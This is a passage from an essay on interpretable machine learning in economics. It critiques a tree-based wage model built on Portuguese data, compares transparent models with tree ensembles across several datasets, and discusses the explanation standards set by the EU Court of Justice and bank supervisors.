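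Bakirov and colleagues use Portuguese administrative data from 2012 to 2019, with about 3.4 million yearly observations on 750,000 full-time workers in 96,000 private firms. One decision tree sorts the workers into groups and another sorts the firms, and predictions were best with 512 groups of each. Boosted trees then predict wages from the characteristics and the groups. The model that predicts each wage is trained without data on that worker or that firm, which avoids the overlap between training and test data that probably inflated the forest's measured accuracy in the Michigan travel survey.

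For the final comparison they set aside a random sample of firms with all their workers.

| Model | R² on new firms | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, age and year only | 0.043 | 0.174 |
| Least squares, all predictors | 0.415 | 0.106 |
| Least squares with squared terms | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| Least squares with squared and cubed terms | 0.408 | 0.108 |
| TWICE | 0.493 | 0.092 |

The boosted model's error is 13% below the best regression's, although Bakirov and colleagues report a gain of roughly 15%. This is a real improvement on three million observations, but the regressions allow curved effects of single predictors and no interactions. The table therefore doesn't show how a transparent model with interactions would have done.

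They then draw partial dependence curves. Unlike Friedman's, these curves hold the other predictors at their medians or most common values instead of letting them vary over the sample. Each curve therefore describes one representative kind of worker, and the captions misleadingly call the curves averages over all workers.

| Predictor | Generic workers | Specialised workers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
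| Age | Wages rise, then flatten after the mid-forties | Steeper early growth, above all for graduates | Steep growth that continues into the fifties |
| Gender gap | Roughly constant over working life | Widens after the late thirties | Small at first, largest at older ages |
| Tenure | Almost flat | Moderate rise | Steep early gains that taper off |
| Firm size | Flat or slightly falling | Flat or slightly falling | Flat, with a mild fall in the largest firms |

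Accumulated local effects confirm the concave age profile and the gains from tenure. They also show that wages rise with revenue per worker, but more slowly when revenue per worker is high.

Bakirov and colleagues say that their framework combines strong prediction with "economically interpretable relationships", and they treat its accuracy on new firms as a reason to believe the curves. They also write that accuracy does not make the model structural, meaning that the model doesn't represent the decisions that produce wages, and that the curves are descriptive summaries and not causal responses. So the relationships they call interpretable describe how wages differ between kinds of workers and firms.

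The age profile is the most convincing part, because human capital theory predicted decades ago that earnings rise quickly early in a career and flatten later, and the trees could have produced another shape. Other interpretations came after the results. Managers' wages rise with age in visible steps, which Bakirov and colleagues connect to promotions. But every tree ensemble predicts in steps, so steps would appear even if managers' pay rose smoothly. Predicted wages also dip during the first months in a job. Bakirov and colleagues mainly attribute this to many new hires in Portugal being on low-paid traineeships, but add that workers may accept lower pay in return for training, and the curve fits both explanations.

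The result for firm size shows how hard it is for a curve to fail a comparison with earlier research. One of the best-established findings in labour economics is that large firms pay more, but the boosted model shows no premium for size once the other predictors are fixed. Bakirov and colleagues took the curves that agreed with earlier research as confirmation, yet they took the disagreement over size as a discovery that large firms pay more because they employ better-qualified people and are more productive. That may well be true. But one of the predictors held fixed is revenue per worker, and if growing larger makes a firm more productive, holding it fixed removes part of the effect of size. A flat curve is then compatible with a large causal effect of size, so the study goes beyond a descriptive summary when it concludes that the premium is "not a direct causal effect of size".

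Bakirov and colleagues also recommend the model for policy exercises that change the distribution of education or productivity. Such an exercise assumes that a worker who gains a degree will earn what similar workers with degrees earn now, which is the causal interpretation they decline to make elsewhere.

Bakirov and colleagues also divide the variance of wages into parts. Differences between groups of workers account for 28%, differences between groups of firms for 9%, and the tendency of high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms for 12%. Interactions between the two sets of groups add 7%. The remaining 45% lies within groups, among people who look alike in the data, and some of it reflects unrecorded ability. The standard method attributes 59% to workers, 20% to firms and 7% to the matching of the two. They provide no formal inference for their shares.

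### Transparent models and what they cost

Rudin would ask why anyone should explain a black box when a transparent model might predict as well. She calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improved the predictions much more. She also cites a list of three rules based on age and past crimes that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

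Three kinds of transparent model come close to tree ensembles.

**Splines with selected interactions.** Flachaire, Hué and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Using Partial Linear Models*, the published version of GAM(L)A, add up one smooth curve per predictor and a selection of products of two predictors:

$$Y = \sum_j g_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{jk} X_j X_k + \varepsilon$$

This model has an ordinary derivative, $g_j'(X_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \gamma_{jk} X_k$, so an economist can read a partial effect directly. The products are hard to choose because they are correlated with the curves. The method therefore subtracts from the outcome and from each product whatever the smooth curves can predict, and uses the remainders to select products. In the working paper's simulations, one version found 85% of the true interactions with this step and 45% without it.

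Partial dependence provides graphs of the estimated relationships for random forests and XGBoost, although Flachaire and colleagues say that no such graphs are available. The graphs from their own model differ because, together with the interaction coefficients, they are the whole model. But a single graph can still mislead. In their model of house prices around Boston, the curve for the share of lower-status residents has a positive slope above 5.87%, which would mean that poorer areas are more expensive. That slope leaves out four interactions, with variables such as the tax rate and the distance to employment centres. Flachaire and colleagues recommend computing the slope with the interactions included, at realistic values of those variables.

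In boosted trees with two splits per path, each leaf depends on one or two predictors. Yang and colleagues add up all the leaves that depend only on, say, temperature to get a curve, and all those that depend on both temperature and hour to get a grid, which they show as a heat map. The curves and grids add up exactly to the ensemble's prediction, so together they describe the model completely. In one simulation, the fitted model had ten curves and 45 grids. Removing the trivial ones left five curves and one grid, the same as in the true formula, and lowered the error from about 0.51 to about 0.43.

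Liu and colleagues, who described the household income ensemble, select a few of an ensemble's rules, shorten them and give them new weights. For intensive-care patients, this produces a ten-line scorecard that predicts the length of stay, and a nurse could compute the prediction by hand. One line adds 1.86 days for patients with more than 21 different groups of diagnoses, and another subtracts 0.85 days for those with at most seven.

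The table compares these models with an unrestricted ensemble and a simple model on the same data.

| Data | Measure | Ensemble | Transparent model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household income | R² | 0.55 | 0.50 (ten rules) | 0.28 (one tree) |
| Length of intensive care | R² | 0.32 | 0.31 (ten rules) | 0.21 (one tree) |
| Boston house prices | Squared error | 9.73 | 9.59 (splines, 22 interactions) | 23.94 (least squares) |
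| Credit card applications | AUC | 0.996 | 0.995 (splines) | 0.924 (least squares) |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | Error in logs | 0.395 | 0.413 (two splits) | 0.662 (one split) |
| Default in Taiwan | AUC | 0.776 | 0.774 (two splits) | 0.772 (one split) |

The large gaps in accuracy are between the ensembles and the simplest models, and the transparent models close most of them. This supports Rudin's main point, with some reservations. The Boston figure is for the best of six versions of the spline model, whose errors ranged from 9.59 to 10.80, though a formal test found no significant difference between any of them and the forest or XGBoost. Another transparent model, a linear regression with thresholds taken from small trees, did worse on the Boston data, with an error of 13.73. Across the datasets of Liu and colleagues, replacing the ensemble with ten rules loses a median of about 10% of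 its R².

Calling some of these models "transparent" is also generous. With two splits per path, the model for Taiwan has 18 curves and about 93 grids. A person can read each chart but can't hold all of them in mind at once, so the model is decomposable but not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

A transparent model does not necessarily provide a partial effect. Two-split trees and rule lists predict in steps, so an economist who needs an elasticity has the same trouble with them as with a forest. Only the splines provide a derivative. None of the three shows what causes an outcome. One of the intensive-care rules adds 2.93 days to the predicted stay of ventilated patients with many diagnoses and more than nine readings of their breathing volume in the first day. Taking fewer readings would change the prediction but would hardly affect how long patients stay.

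For an economist, the case for the transparent model is that it removes one source of error. The description matches the model exactly, so there is no need to ask whether a curve hides an interaction. But the model leaves open, as the forest did, whether the described relation holds in the population or is causal.

### What courts and bank supervisors ask for

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explaining automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer's finances insufficient. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved.

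The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court indicated that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

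This demand is closer to a partial effect than to transparency in Rudin's sense, since publishing all 32,000 rules of an ensemble would not meet it. A partial dependence curve would probably not meet it either, because it averages over many people. The closest match is the forward marginal effect, which measures how one person's prediction responds to a stated change in an input. With a tree ensemble, a lender has to choose the size of that change carefully. Suppose an applicant earns 1,800 euros a month and the nearest split on income is at 2,000. It would be correct but useless to tell the applicant that another 100 euros would have made no difference, because they need to know about the threshold at 2,000.

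Such an answer describes the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which may raise their score without making them better able to repay. Lipton also asked, well before the ruling, how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not merely appeasing. An authority with access to the model can verify an exact change in its prediction by recomputing it.

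Bank supervisors look at the model as a whole. In its revised guide to internal models of July 2025, the European Central Bank accepts machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, but it expects banks to be able to explain these models and to justify their complexity by better performance. In the United States, five financial agencies asked banks and the public about machine learning in 2021, with a separate set of questions on explainability, but they set no standard. Under the European guide, a bank using the Taiwanese credit data would have to justify hundreds of additional interactions by a gain of 0.002 in the AUC.
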